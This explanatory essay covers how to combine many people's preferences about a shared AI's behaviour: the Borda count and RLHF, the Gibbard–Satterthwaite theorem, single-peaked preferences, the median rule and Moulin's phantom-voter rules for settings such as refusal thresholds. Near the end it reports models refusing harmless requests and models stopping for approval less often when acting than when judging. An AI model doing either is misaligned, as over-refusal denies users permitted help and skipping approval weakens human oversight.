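# Strategyproof ways to combine people's values for a shared AI: restricted preferences, median rules and lotteries

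## Why people may misreport what they want from a shared AI

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. Its classic subject is elections, but the same problem arises when a large population shares one AI system and disagrees about how it should behave, such as whether it should state drug doses or take a side on abortion. If people know how their preferences will be combined, some may get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. Since the 1970s, economists and philosophers have worked out when this incentive exists and which procedures remove it.

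### Participants, options and rules

A *participant* is a person whose reported preferences help decide how the shared AI behaves. An *option* is one way the AI could behave. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that it is not obvious what the options should be for a language model. They could be complete settings of the model's parameters, though nobody could compare these by hand. They could also be possible responses to one prompt, or probability distributions over responses. People might also vote on the principles in a written "constitution" that developers then train the model to follow.

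Each participant ranks the options from best to worst. A *profile* is the list of all participants' preferences, one for each, and a *rule* is a procedure that turns every profile of reports into an outcome. Four properties come up constantly:

- A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. "Better" means better by the participant's own true ranking. The condition is strict: honesty has to be the best policy even for someone who knows every other report in advance.
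- A rule is *unanimous* if it picks an option for certain whenever everyone ranks it first.
- A rule is *dictatorial* if one fixed participant, the dictator, always gets their favourite option.
- A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Some profiles have none, because majorities can run in a circle.

### Training on human feedback as a Borda count

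Developers already combine people's preferences on a large scale, though they usually don't describe it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use the answers to fit a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's score minus the second's.

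This procedure acts like the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. With three options, Borda gives an option two points for each person who ranks it first, one for each who ranks it second and none for a last place. Each person therefore gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, so its total is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the connection. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over the responses it meets, must equal its actual win rate in the data. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against the same responses, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by win rate, which is the Borda order.

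The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response, but real reward models are neural networks that tie the scores together. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, notes that annotation pipelines often oversample some kinds of response and that different people label different pairs. Both change the effective rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce the labels for each pair to a majority verdict. That turns the rule into Copeland's, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Given these differences, Borda is best treated as a good first approximation of RLHF.

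### A lie that pays

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with three colours and five people. For a shared assistant, B could stand for answering questions about drug doses in full, R for answering with a warning, and G for refusing. Three people rank the options B, R, G, and two rank them R, G, B.

Three of the five people rank B first, so B beats both R and G by three to two and is the Condorcet winner. Borda still picks R, which gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points, while B gets 3 × 2 = 6 and G gets 2. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these rankings scores R about 0.31 above B, so it predicts that 58% of people prefer R to B, when only 40% do. Training can magnify this gap. Under Halpern and colleagues' formula for how far training shifts a model towards high scores, a gap of 0.31 at a strength of 10 would make R about 21 times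 as likely as B, if the two responses started out equally likely.

Suppose one B supporter now reports B, G, R. R loses a point, so R and B tie at 6. If the rule breaks ties in favour of B, the lie has made B win. If it breaks them in favour of R, a second B supporter can tell the same lie, which brings R down to 5 and makes B win outright. So no way of breaking ties makes Borda strategyproof.

| Reports | R | B | G | Winner |
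|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 7 | 6 | 2 | R |
| One B supporter reports B, G, R | 6 | 6 | 3 | R or B, by tie-break |
| Two B supporters report B, G, R | 5 | 6 | 4 | B |
| All three report B, G, R; both R supporters report G, R, B | 2 | 6 | 7 | G |

In RLHF, the first lie would be a single false label, with the annotator picking G over R. This lie is also easy to find if the participant knows how the others will vote. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, describe a procedure for finding such lies that works for Borda and many other rules. The participant ranks their favourite first, then fills each lower place with any option that still lets the favourite win. Here, ranking R second would stop the favourite from winning, so the participant tries G.

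Misreporting can elect an option that everyone likes less than another, as the last row of the table shows. Once the B supporters have all buried R, the R supporters can stop B from winning by ranking G first. G then wins, even though all five people prefer R to G. Conitzer and Walsh list other harms that remain even when the outcome is less bad. Well-informed voters gain influence over the rest, everybody spends effort working out how to vote, and the organisers never learn how popular each option really was. The last of these may be the worst for a developer who wants to know what people want from an AI.

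It is much less clear how far this happens in practice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the link to Borda for RLHF and inferred from existing voting theory that annotators have an incentive to misreport. Their experiments did not look for annotators who act on it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that people could influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide, but it also presents this as a vulnerability to expect rather than one already observed. A paid annotator who labels a few hundred pairs out of a very large number has little to gain from misreporting and probably does not know the rule. An organised group that does know the rule would have more reason to misreport in a public process that invites people to set an AI's values.

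### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Replacing Borda with another familiar rule does not remove the incentive to misreport. Conitzer and Walsh show this for plurality voting, where the option with the most first-place votes wins. In their example, one voter ranks a first, another ranks b first and a third ranks c first. Ties are broken alphabetically, so a wins. The third voter ranks b second and a last, so she does better by voting for b, which then wins.

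Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) that this failure is general, and Mark Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975. A deterministic rule that accepts every possible profile of rankings and has at least three attainable options is strategyproof only if it is dictatorial. An option is attainable if it wins for some profile, and a rule is dictatorial if one fixed participant always gets whichever attainable option they rank highest. A unanimous rule makes every option attainable, so with three or more options it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. The theorem is tight, as *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009) notes. Dictatorships are strategyproof, and so are rules with only two possible outcomes, provided that moving an option up in a ranking never makes it lose.

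The proof uses a person's option set, which is the set of outcomes they can bring about by changing their report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. Barberà, in *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives*, observes that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it always gives each person the best option in their own set. If the set held something better, the person would misreport to get it.

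*Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem* (Sen, 2001) first shows that a unanimous, strategyproof rule for two people must pick one of their favourites. Suppose Ann's favourite is a, Ben's is b, and the rule picks a third option, c. If Ben instead reports b first and a second, the rule must pick a or b, because he could get a by ranking it first, as Ann does. It can't pick b, because Ben could then have gained by giving this report in the original situation. So a wins. If Ann now reports a first and b second, a still wins, because otherwise she would gain by going back to her earlier report. Now suppose Ben returns to his original ranking while Ann keeps her new one. If b won, Ben would have had a profitable lie in the previous step. If anything other than a or b won, Ann would gain by ranking b first, since b would then win. So a wins again. But then Ann could have changed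 the original outcome from c to a by reporting a first and b second, which contradicts strategyproofness.

When Ann ranks a first, Ben's option set contains a, by unanimity. Suppose it also contained b but not c. If Ben ranked c first and b second, he would get b, which is neither his favourite nor Ann's, and Sen's argument has already ruled that out. So Ben's set contains either only a, in which case Ann decides, or every option, in which case Ben decides. The same person must decide under all of Ann's rankings. Suppose one of her reports secured a particular option and left Ben no choice. Whenever Ben was about to impose something she liked less than that option, she would gain by switching to that report, which a strategyproof rule can't allow. Applying this argument a few times shows that she decides under every ranking. Sen extends the result to larger groups by induction, merging two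 people into one voter and then showing that there is still a dictator when the two vote separately.

The theorem concerns only false reports. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) uses "manipulation" much more broadly, to include persuading people to hold different values, asking them loaded questions, and deciding who counts as a member of society. A strategyproof rule prevents none of these. If a campaign changes what people sincerely want from the AI, the outcome can change even though every report is honest.

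### Which assumptions can give way

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result needs four assumptions.

- At least three options are attainable. With two, majority voting is strategyproof, but then whoever picks the two behaviours that go to a vote has most of the power.
- Participants may hold any ranking. Sen's proof in fact needs less: for every two options, somebody must be able to rank the one first and the other second. How people order the options lower down does not matter.
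- The rule is deterministic, so that the same reports always give the same option.
- No money changes hands. Economists know strategyproof rules that charge each participant for the loss their report causes to others, such as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. These need people to put a price on how an AI behaves. Baum's remark about markets, that wealthier people can have their values counted more, is a reason to hesitate before importing prices into this setting.

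For a shared AI with many possible behaviours and no payments, the two assumptions left to relax are that any ranking can occur and that chance plays no part. Allowing chance helps less than one might hope, because Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) extended his theorem to lotteries. Restricting the rankings helps a good deal more if the restriction is true. The best-known case is single-peaked preferences, where the options lie on one agreed line and each person likes them less as they get further from that person's best point in either direction. Sen's condition fails there, since nobody ranks one end of the line first and the other end second when something lies between them. Conitzer and Walsh warn that the organisers of a vote cannot make people's preferences single-peaked, and that throwing out the ballots that do not fit forces those voters to misreport.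 The same warning applies to every restriction of this kind.

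## Single-peaked preferences and the median rule

In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black described single-peaked preferences, a condition under which majority voting works well. The condition also turned out to offer a way around Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, which came a quarter of a century later. *A Unified Approach to Strategy-Proofness for Single-Peaked Preferences* (Weymark, 2011) gives the two standard cases, choosing how much of a public good to provide and choosing among political candidates who stand on a line from left to right. For a shared AI, the line could be a scale for how readily an assistant answers risky medical questions, from 0 (it refuses them all) to 10 (it answers every one in full).

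### The exact condition

Suppose the options are arranged in order on a line and a person ranks them by preference. The person's *peak* is the option they rank first. Their ranking is *single-peaked* on the line if, of any two options on the same side of the peak, they prefer the one nearer the peak. They can rank two options on opposite sides of the peak in either order. For example, if the options are numbers in increasing order, someone with a peak at 4 may like 10 better than 3, as long as they like everything from 5 to 9 better than 10.

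Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, prove that two other conditions are each equivalent to single-peakedness. One is that the person never prefers both of two options to a third that lies between them. The other is that, for every number k, the person's k favourite options are consecutive on the line. It follows that the last place in the ranking must go to one of the two ends of the line, the second-to-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on, which gives 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings for m options. On the 0–10 scale, which has 11 options, 1,024 of the 39,916,800 possible rankings are single-peaked.

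With three options, four of the six rankings fit. The two that fail put the middle option last.

| Ranking, best to worst | Fits the line refuse – warn – answer in full? |
|---|---|
| refuse, warn, answer | yes |
| warn, refuse, answer | yes |
| warn, answer, refuse | yes |
| answer, warn, refuse | yes |
| refuse, answer, warn | no |
| answer, refuse, warn | no |

A profile is single-peaked if everybody's ranking is single-peaked on the same line. Sharing the line is the demanding part, since any one ranking is single-peaked on some line. No line works for Condorcet's cycle, in which one person ranks refuse > warn > answer, another ranks warn > answer > refuse, and a third ranks answer > refuse > warn. Each option comes last once, so whichever option goes in the middle of the line, somebody ranks it last, and a single-peaked ranking of three options never puts the middle one last.

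The five people's true rankings in the earlier Borda example are single-peaked on the line in the table, but the false ranking that worked there (answer, refuse, warn) is not. The results below assume that everyone knows the line in advance. Otherwise, as Elkind and colleagues note, a misreport could change the line.

### What the condition does not require

People with single-peaked preferences must share a view of which options lie between which others, but they need not agree about what the AI should do. Two people with exactly opposite rankings can both fit the same line, with their peaks at opposite ends.

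A numerical scale doesn't guarantee single-peaked preferences. Somebody might think that a partial answer about drug doses is the worst of all, because it tells people enough to try something but not enough to do it safely. They would rank 10 first, then 0, and 5 last. Economists call a ranking *single-dipped* if it has one worst point and approval rises on both sides of it. Elkind and colleagues report that if everybody's ranking has this shape, a strategyproof rule can have at most two possible outcomes, the two ends of the line. A ranking may also have neither shape. *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (2026) gives the example of someone who, of four points on a line, likes the first best, then the third, then the second, then the fourth.

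Conitzer argues in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) that single-peakedness is more believable for real quantities, such as the size of a budget, than for politics, where the left–right spectrum only approximates something more complicated. A scale of medical readiness is probably closer to the political case, because it compresses many behaviours into one number, so two people who both say 6 may be picturing different assistants.

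*Single-crossing* preferences are easy to confuse with single-peaked ones, but they place the people in a line rather than the options. For any two options, everyone who prefers the first must stand on one side of everyone who prefers the second. Ordering people by how much risk they tolerate might produce this. Neither condition implies the other. Elkind and colleagues give a single-crossing profile with the rankings (in the terms used here) refuse, warn, answer; answer, refuse, warn; and answer, warn, refuse. Again each option comes last once, so the profile isn't single-peaked. For a profile that is single-peaked but not single-crossing, take four settings in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and four people who rank them 3-2-1-4, 3-2-4-1, 2-3-1-4 and 2-3-4-1. The people split two against two over settings 2 and 3, and also over settings 1 and 4, but into different pairs. In a single-crossing line,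 both splits would have to fall in the middle, so the pairs would be the same.

Single-crossing preferences also allow good rules. Saporiti (2008), in *Strategy-Proofness and Single-Crossing*, proved that the anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof rules on a maximal single-crossing domain are medians of the reported favourites and some fixed extra ballots. (A rule is anonymous if it treats all participants alike.)

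### Black's theorem

By Black's theorem, the median peak is a Condorcet winner if preferences are single-peaked on one line and the number of people is odd. The median peak is the middle one when the peaks are in order.

When preferences are single-peaked and the number of people is odd, a majority prefers the median peak to any other option. To see why, suppose there are 2k + 1 people, and compare the median peak m with any option x above it. At least k + 1 people, a majority, have peaks at or below m. For each of them, m is either their peak or lies between their peak and x, so they prefer m to x. The same argument works for any option below m.

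Suppose five people have peaks at 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9 on the medical scale. The median, 4, beats every higher option with the votes of the people at 1, 3 and 4, and every lower option with the votes of the people at 4, 8 and 9. With an even number of people there are two middle peaks, and no option at or between them loses a majority vote.

### Why nobody gains by lying

The *median rule* collects one reported peak from each participant and picks the middle one. To see that it is strategyproof for an odd number of participants, take any reports by the others and let m be the outcome when a given person reports honestly.

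- If her peak is m, she has her favourite already.
- If her peak is below m, her report counts among those below the median. Any other report at or below m leaves the median where it is. A report above m either leaves it there or pushes it up, away from her peak, and single-peakedness means that she likes the new outcome less.
- If her peak is above m, the same argument applies in mirror image.

Her option set, the outcomes she can bring about by changing her report, shows the same thing. It runs from the lower to the higher of the two middle reports among the others. For the person at 8, the other reports are 1, 3, 4 and 9, so his option set runs from 3 to 4. An honest report gets him 4, the best point in it. In general, the median rule gives each person the point of their option set nearest to their peak, which is what strategyproofness requires.

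A group also cannot misreport in a way that benefits all its members. Suppose some people coordinate their reports and raise the median from m to a higher point. A majority had peaks at or below m, and if all of them had still reported at or below m, the median could not have risen. So at least one of them joined the group and reported a value above m. That person likes the new outcome less, because it is further from their peak than m was. The people at 8 and 9 would need help from somebody at 1, 3 or 4, who would be worse off as a result.

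This protection doesn't cover bribes or duplicate accounts. The people at 8 and 9 could pay the person at 4 to report 8, which would move the median to 8. If the person at 8 instead registered two extra accounts, the reports would be 1, 3, 4, 8, 8, 8 and 9, and the median would again be 8. Baum's point that manipulation includes deciding who counts as a participant applies here.

With an even number of participants, averaging the two middle peaks isn't strategyproof. If the peaks are 1, 3, 4 and 8, the average is 3.5, and the person at 4 can get exactly 4 by reporting 5. Always taking the lower of the two middle peaks is strategyproof, by the argument above.

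Conitzer also points out that the rule needs only each person's favourite to find the winner, not their whole ranking. Annotators who are used to comparing pairs of responses could identify their favourite setting by comparing pairs of settings. A person who prefers setting 5 to setting 6 must have a peak at 5 or below, so each well-chosen comparison cuts the remaining range roughly in half. Four comparisons are enough to find a peak among the eleven settings.

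### The median against the mean

Most people asked to combine five numbers would probably take the average. The mean of 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9 is 5. If the person at 8 reports 10 instead, the total rises from 25 to 27 and the mean to 5.4, which is closer to 8. His option set runs from 3.4 to 5.4, so an honest report doesn't give him the best point in it.

Everyone else can make the same calculation. The person at 1 reports 0 to pull the mean down, and the person at 9 reports 10 to pull it up. The reports can settle only when nobody can gain by changing theirs, which for these five people happens only at 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The mean is then 4, which matches the median peak only by accident. If the middle person's peak were at 7 instead of 4, the reports would settle at 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10. The mean would then be 6, while the median peak would be 7.

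The data suffer as well. Five people with varied views, one of them fairly moderate, would look like two camps of extremists.

| Change to the reports | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 1, 3, 4, 8, 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Person at 8 reports 10 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Everyone exaggerates until nobody can gain: 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | no reason to | 4 |

### What the median ignores

The median doesn't depend on how far the people on either side are from it. If the person at 9 moved to 5, the median would still be 4. It also doesn't depend on how strongly people feel. The person at 1 may have lost a relative to an overdose, while the person at 4 may have picked a number almost at random.

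How bad this is depends partly on how people's losses grow with distance from their peaks. If everyone loses one unit for each step, the total loss is 3 + 1 + 0 + 4 + 5 = 13 at the median of 4 and 14 at the mean of 5. The median always minimizes this total. If losses grow with the square of the distance, the total is 51 at the median and 46 at the mean, and the mean always does best. So the mean is better only if losses grow much faster than distance. That may well be true for people who think an assistant's answers could kill somebody.

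The mean also depends on how the developer numbers the settings. Suppose the developer had labelled the same eleven settings 0, 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100. The five honest reports would be 1, 9, 16, 64 and 81. Their mean is 34.2, which is closest to the setting that used to be 6, whereas their median is 16, the old 4. This matters a good deal because nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 on the original scale is as large as the step from 8 to 9.

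Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, go further and treat insensitivity as a virtue. They borrow from robust statistics, which studies estimates that a few wild observations can't upset, and they don't assume strategyproofness at all. One of their conditions is that the rule, which may return several options at once, must never include an option that could lose a majority vote to an option it leaves out, given the peaks and whatever people's rankings may be further down. Another, tail invariance, is that changing only the lowest and the highest peak must not change the outcome. For an odd number of people, the median rule is the only efficient rule that meets both conditions. (A rule is efficient if it never picks an option when everyone prefers some other one.)

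The first condition seems reasonable. Tail invariance is harder to accept, because it comes close to assuming what is in dispute. A statistician is right to distrust a wild measurement, which is probably a mistake, but an extreme opinion about medical advice can be sincere, and the person who holds it may be the one the policy affects most.

A better defence of the median is that no strategyproof rule could take account of how strongly people feel. Elkind and colleagues report that, on a line with single-peaked preferences, any strategyproof rule that can reach every option depends only on the peaks. If a deterministic rule gave extra weight to people who said they felt strongly, without charging them for it, everybody would have a reason to say so.

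The lack of compromise is a more serious fault, at least in a polarised population. With peaks at 1, 1, 1, 9 and 9, the median is 1. If one person moves from 1 to 9, the median becomes 9, while the mean rises only from 4.2 to 5.8. A policy that swings across most of the scale because one person in five changed their mind is hard to defend to the losing side, even though the majority gets exactly what it wants.

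### Which preferences allow good rules

Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that when preferences are single-peaked on a fixed line, a rule is anonymous, efficient and strategyproof exactly when it picks the median of the reported peaks and some fixed extra peaks, called *phantom voters*, that the designer adds. Much work since then has studied the converse question of which preferences make such rules possible.

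Strategyproofness doesn't strictly require single-peaked preferences. If every profile that can occur has a Condorcet winner, the rule that picks it is strategyproof. Elkind and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a wins when everyone is honest, and one person could make b win by lying. She must prefer b to a, so she isn't in the majority that prefers a to b. That majority remains after her lie, so b can't be the Condorcet winner. Sets of rankings that always produce consistent majorities can be larger than the single-peaked set. According to *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (2026), the largest such set for eight options has 224 rankings, against 128 for the single-peaked one. Both are small fractions of the 40,320 possible rankings, and it is hard to think of a reason why people's views about an AI would fall into the larger set.

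Single-peakedness becomes necessary again if we ask slightly more of the rules. Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, study the two "extreme" rules on a line, which pick the lowest and the highest reported peak. Both are anonymous and efficient whatever people's preferences are. If every option could be someone's favourite, the two rules are both strategyproof only if all preferences are single-peaked on that line. On the medical scale, for example, suppose one person has a peak at 8 but prefers 0 to 4, and everyone else reports 4. The lowest-peak rule picks 4, but she can get 0 by reporting 0. Bhattacharya and Pramanik prove the same result for trees, where the options branch instead of lying in a row. Chatterji, Sen and Zeng (2016), in *A characterization of single-peaked preferences via random social choice functions*, had already derived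 single-peakedness on trees by assuming a well-behaved strategyproof lottery that leaves room for compromise options.

The condition can be looser if one good rule is enough. *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains* (Chatterji and Zeng, 2022) connects the existence of an anonymous, strategyproof rule that uses only people's favourites with *semi-single-peaked* preferences. These have a threshold somewhere on the line, say at 5. A person with a peak at 8 must then like 7 better than 6, 6 better than 5, and 5 better than anything below it, but can rank 9 and 10 anywhere after 8. So a rule for choosing an AI policy could still work when some people have odd preferences at the extremes, but it would lean towards the threshold.

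A developer might want a range instead of a point, for example an assistant that moves between 3 and 6 depending on the user. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) finds that, among rules that use only each person's favourite range, the median rule with an odd number of people is the only one that is efficient, anonymous and strategyproof. It also finds that no efficient and anonymous rule of this kind prevents groups from gaining by misreporting together, since people can trade one end of the range for the other. Suppose three people favour 2–6, 3–7 and 4–5. The median of the lower ends is 3 and the median of the upper ends is 6, so the outcome is 3–6. If the first person cares mostly about the lower end and the second mostly about the upper end, they can both report 2–7. The outcome is then 2–7, which gives each of them the end they care about.

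Many users of an assistant will have no view on medical questions. *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (2026) adds people who are indifferent among all the options to the usual single-peaked ones. Every efficient and strategyproof rule on this larger domain also prevents any group from making all its members better off by misreporting. Such rules can't be expected to stop a group from helping some members without hurting the others, because an indifferent person loses nothing by reporting whatever a friend wants.

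### When some people don't fit

In a large population, a few people will surely have preferences that aren't single-peaked, and they may be able to manipulate the median rule. In *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, Yoshimura (2026) measures how many of the other reports they would need to know to lie safely. A lie is *safe* if it might leave the liar better off than honesty and can't leave them worse off, whatever the unknown reports are. With an odd number n of participants, nobody who knows fewer than (n + 1)/2 of the other reports has a safe lie under the median rule. No anonymous, unanimous rule that uses only people's favourites can do better if it also meets the mild condition that switching your vote to the current winner never makes it lose.

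With five people, the threshold is three known reports. Suppose the person who wants 8 would rather have 0 than anything from 1 to 4. If she knows that three others report 0, 0 and 4, honesty will give her something between 0 and 4, whatever the last person reports. Reporting 0 guarantees her 0, so the lie is safe. If she knows only the two reports of 0, the other two people might both report 8. Honesty would then give her 8, her first choice, while the lie would give her 0. Under the lowest-peak rule, the same lie is safe if she knows of a single report of 4.

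Yoshimura notes, however, that the median is among the most manipulable rules in its class when rules are compared by how many kinds of preference could ever let someone gain by lying. The information threshold seems a more useful measure for a public process with a million participants, where nobody will know half a million reports. But it only covers people who refuse all risk. Someone with a good opinion poll may be fairly sure which side of the scale will win, and that could be enough for them to try lying.

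## Setting a numerical AI policy with phantom voters

The median rule belongs to a larger family of rules that give nobody a reason to lie. A developer may want to require more than a bare majority before an assistant becomes more permissive, or to make the starting value hard to change. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, characterized the whole family and so showed which rules of this kind are possible.

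### Moulin's theorem

Suppose n participants vote on a line, and each may have any single-peaked preferences. By the theorem, the anonymous, efficient and strategyproof rules are then those that choose the median of the n reported peaks and n − 1 phantom voters set by the designer. There is always a single median because the total, 2n − 1, is odd.

These rules have the three properties. The proof that the median rule is strategyproof allows the other reports to take any values, so it still works when some of them are fixed phantoms. The rules are efficient because there are fewer phantoms than participants, which keeps the median between the lowest and highest real peaks.

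More surprisingly, no other rule has all three properties. Under any rule that does, if everyone else's report is fixed, one woman's option set is an unbroken stretch of the line, and strategyproofness means she gets the point in it nearest her peak. So the outcome is her own report if it lies in the stretch, and otherwise the nearer end. The two ends are what she would get by reporting 0 and by reporting 10. The same reasoning applies to the next person in each of those two cases, and so on through the group. The rule is therefore determined by what it picks when each person reports either 0 or 10. Because it treats everyone alike, only the number of people who report 10 matters in those cases. Weymark gives the full proof.

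With five people, this leaves six numbers, which are the outcomes when 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 people report 10 and the rest report 0. Efficiency requires the first to be 0 and the last to be 10, and the other four are the phantoms. A developer can therefore choose the phantoms by answering concrete questions, such as what the policy should be if two people want the maximum and three want the minimum.

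If the rule need not be efficient, the first and last numbers can also be chosen freely, so the rule has n + 1 phantoms. Moulin's result then covers every anonymous and strategyproof rule that uses only the peaks. Six phantoms at 3, 3, 3, 7, 7 and 7 keep the policy between 3 and 7 whatever five people report. Five people who all want 9 would get 7, but a developer with a legal or safety limit might accept that inefficiency. Six phantoms at 5 fix the policy at 5. Elkind and colleagues note that the theorem also holds if the rule must resist groups who misreport together, because every strategyproof rule of this kind does so when preferences are single-peaked on a line.

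### Majorities, supermajorities and defaults

The phantoms set a quota for each level of the scale, which is the number of people needed to bring the policy up to that level. The policy reaches a given level exactly when at least n of the real peaks and phantoms combined are at or above it. Each phantom at or above the level therefore lowers its quota by one. The table applies five sets of phantoms to the same five peaks, 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9.

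| Phantoms | Outcome | What it takes to move the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 4 | three people, in either direction |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 3 | four people to raise it, two to lower it |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | all five, to leave 2 in either direction |
| 0, 2, 2, 10 | 3 | four people, to leave 2 in either direction |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | one more person for every two steps up |

The phantoms at 0, 0, 10 and 10 cancel out, which gives the plain median, a majority rule. With phantoms at 0, 0, 0 and 10, the outcome is 3, the highest level that four of the five people support. Raising the policy now takes a supermajority, while any two people can hold it down, so the rule makes sense only if an assistant that is too permissive is clearly worse than one that is too strict. With 900 participants and a two-thirds requirement, the developer would put 300 phantoms at 10 and 599 at 0.

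With all four phantoms at the default of 2, the policy stays there unless all five people want to move it in the same direction, and then it moves only as far as the person who wants the smallest change. With a million people and every phantom at 2, someone will almost certainly disagree, so in practice the developer who chose 2 sets the policy. Putting two phantoms at 2 and one at each end of the scale makes a more reasonable default, because four of the five people are enough to move it.

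The evenly spaced phantoms (2, 4, 6, 8) address the complaint that the median ignores compromise. With peaks at 1, 1, 1, 9 and 9 they give 4, and if one person moves from 1 to 9 they give 6, whereas the median jumps from 1 to 9. *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (Aziz, Lam and colleagues, 2021) calls this the Uniform Phantom mechanism and proves that it is the only strategyproof and unanimous rule that picks the average whenever everyone sits at one end or the other. The rule also limits how far the outcome can be from a minority. If two people in five share a peak, the outcome is never more than three-fifths of the scale away from them. Aziz and colleagues assume that people dislike equal distances on either side of their peak equally, but point out that Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result without that assumption in *New Characterizations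 of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*.

Aziz and colleagues also show that when people vote strategically under the average and nobody can gain by changing their report, the outcome is the one the Uniform Phantom mechanism picks from honest reports. In the two earlier examples of exaggeration, the mean settled at 4 and at 6, and evenly spaced phantoms give the same results from honest reports. A developer who likes the average can therefore use evenly spaced phantoms to get the result it would lead to anyway, and collect honest reports too. Unlike phantoms placed only at the two ends, however, evenly spaced phantoms give results that depend on how the developer numbers the settings, as the mean does.

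### Which settings people could vote on

Some AI agent settings are already numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent should stop and ask a human if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. People could report their preferred value, or peak, for both the threshold and the spending limit.

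Participants can disagree about the threshold for good reasons. Suppose a right action is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one is worth −C, while asking first always leads to the right action but reduces its value by 0.3. Acting unasked is then better only if the agent's confidence is above (C + 0.7)/(C + 1). Someone who puts C at 2 wants a threshold of 90%, and someone who puts it at 5 wants 95%. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on voice agents, uses the same values to show how hard such thresholds are to meet. An agent that is 95% sure that the user is talking to it, 95% sure who is speaking and 95% sure of the words is only about 86% sure overall, which is enough only for actions with C up to about 1.1.

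Getting the agent to follow the chosen number is a separate problem. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that, across 156 scenarios, every model stopped to ask less often when it was acting than when it was judging someone else's proposed action. A public vote for 95% might therefore produce an agent that behaves as if the public had chosen a lower number.

A refusal threshold could be the estimated probability of harm above which an assistant declines to answer. People would probably differ here too. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that users with a strong need for definite answers may react worse to frequent refusals. But "strictness" may not be one quantity. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones. Llama-3-8B complied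 with only 0.30% of the harmful requests but refused 11.12% of the harmless ones. A vote can set one model's cut-off but can't determine how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, which may be what people care about most.

The length of safety warnings is simpler, since everyone can count sentences.

### When a setting gives people one peak

A person's preferences over a setting are single-peaked if their utility is concave, meaning that each extra step adds less than the one before, or takes away more. Once a step makes things worse, every later step makes them worse still, so there is one rise and one fall. (The only exception is a tie between two neighbouring settings at the top.)

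Preferences over the length of a warning may well be single-peaked. Suppose a warning of x sentences gives a reader a benefit of a√x, because the first sentences matter most, and uses up one unit of patience per sentence. The net benefit, a√x − x, is concave and peaks at x = (a/2)². Readers with a equal to 2, 4 and 6 want 1, 4 and 9 sentences, so they disagree about length even though each has single-peaked preferences.

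Concavity is sufficient for a single peak but not necessary, as the confidence threshold shows. Raising the threshold slightly from t makes the agent also ask about tasks on which its confidence is t. This helps exactly if t is below the person's break-even point. If that point is 90%, raising the threshold helps until it reaches 90% and hurts after that, whatever the mix of tasks. Utility may rise steeply where there are many tasks and hardly at all where there are few, so it need not be concave, but it still has a single peak. This assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate.

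For the same reason, stretching or squeezing a scale is harmless as long as the order stays the same. Problems arise when settings in the middle have worse effects than those at either end. Suppose an agent asks for approval of x actions in every ten, and a request always lets the user catch a mistake. If the agent never asks, the user watches closely and catches 90% of its mistakes. Once it asks about some actions, the user assumes that it will ask whenever something matters, and catches only 10% of the mistakes in the other actions. The share of mistakes caught is then 90% at x = 0, 19% at x = 1, 55% at x = 5 and 100% at x = 10. If we subtract two percentage points per request for annoyance, the totals are 90, 17, 45 and 80. This user likes 0 best, then 10, and likes 1 least.

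### Ballots that name a range

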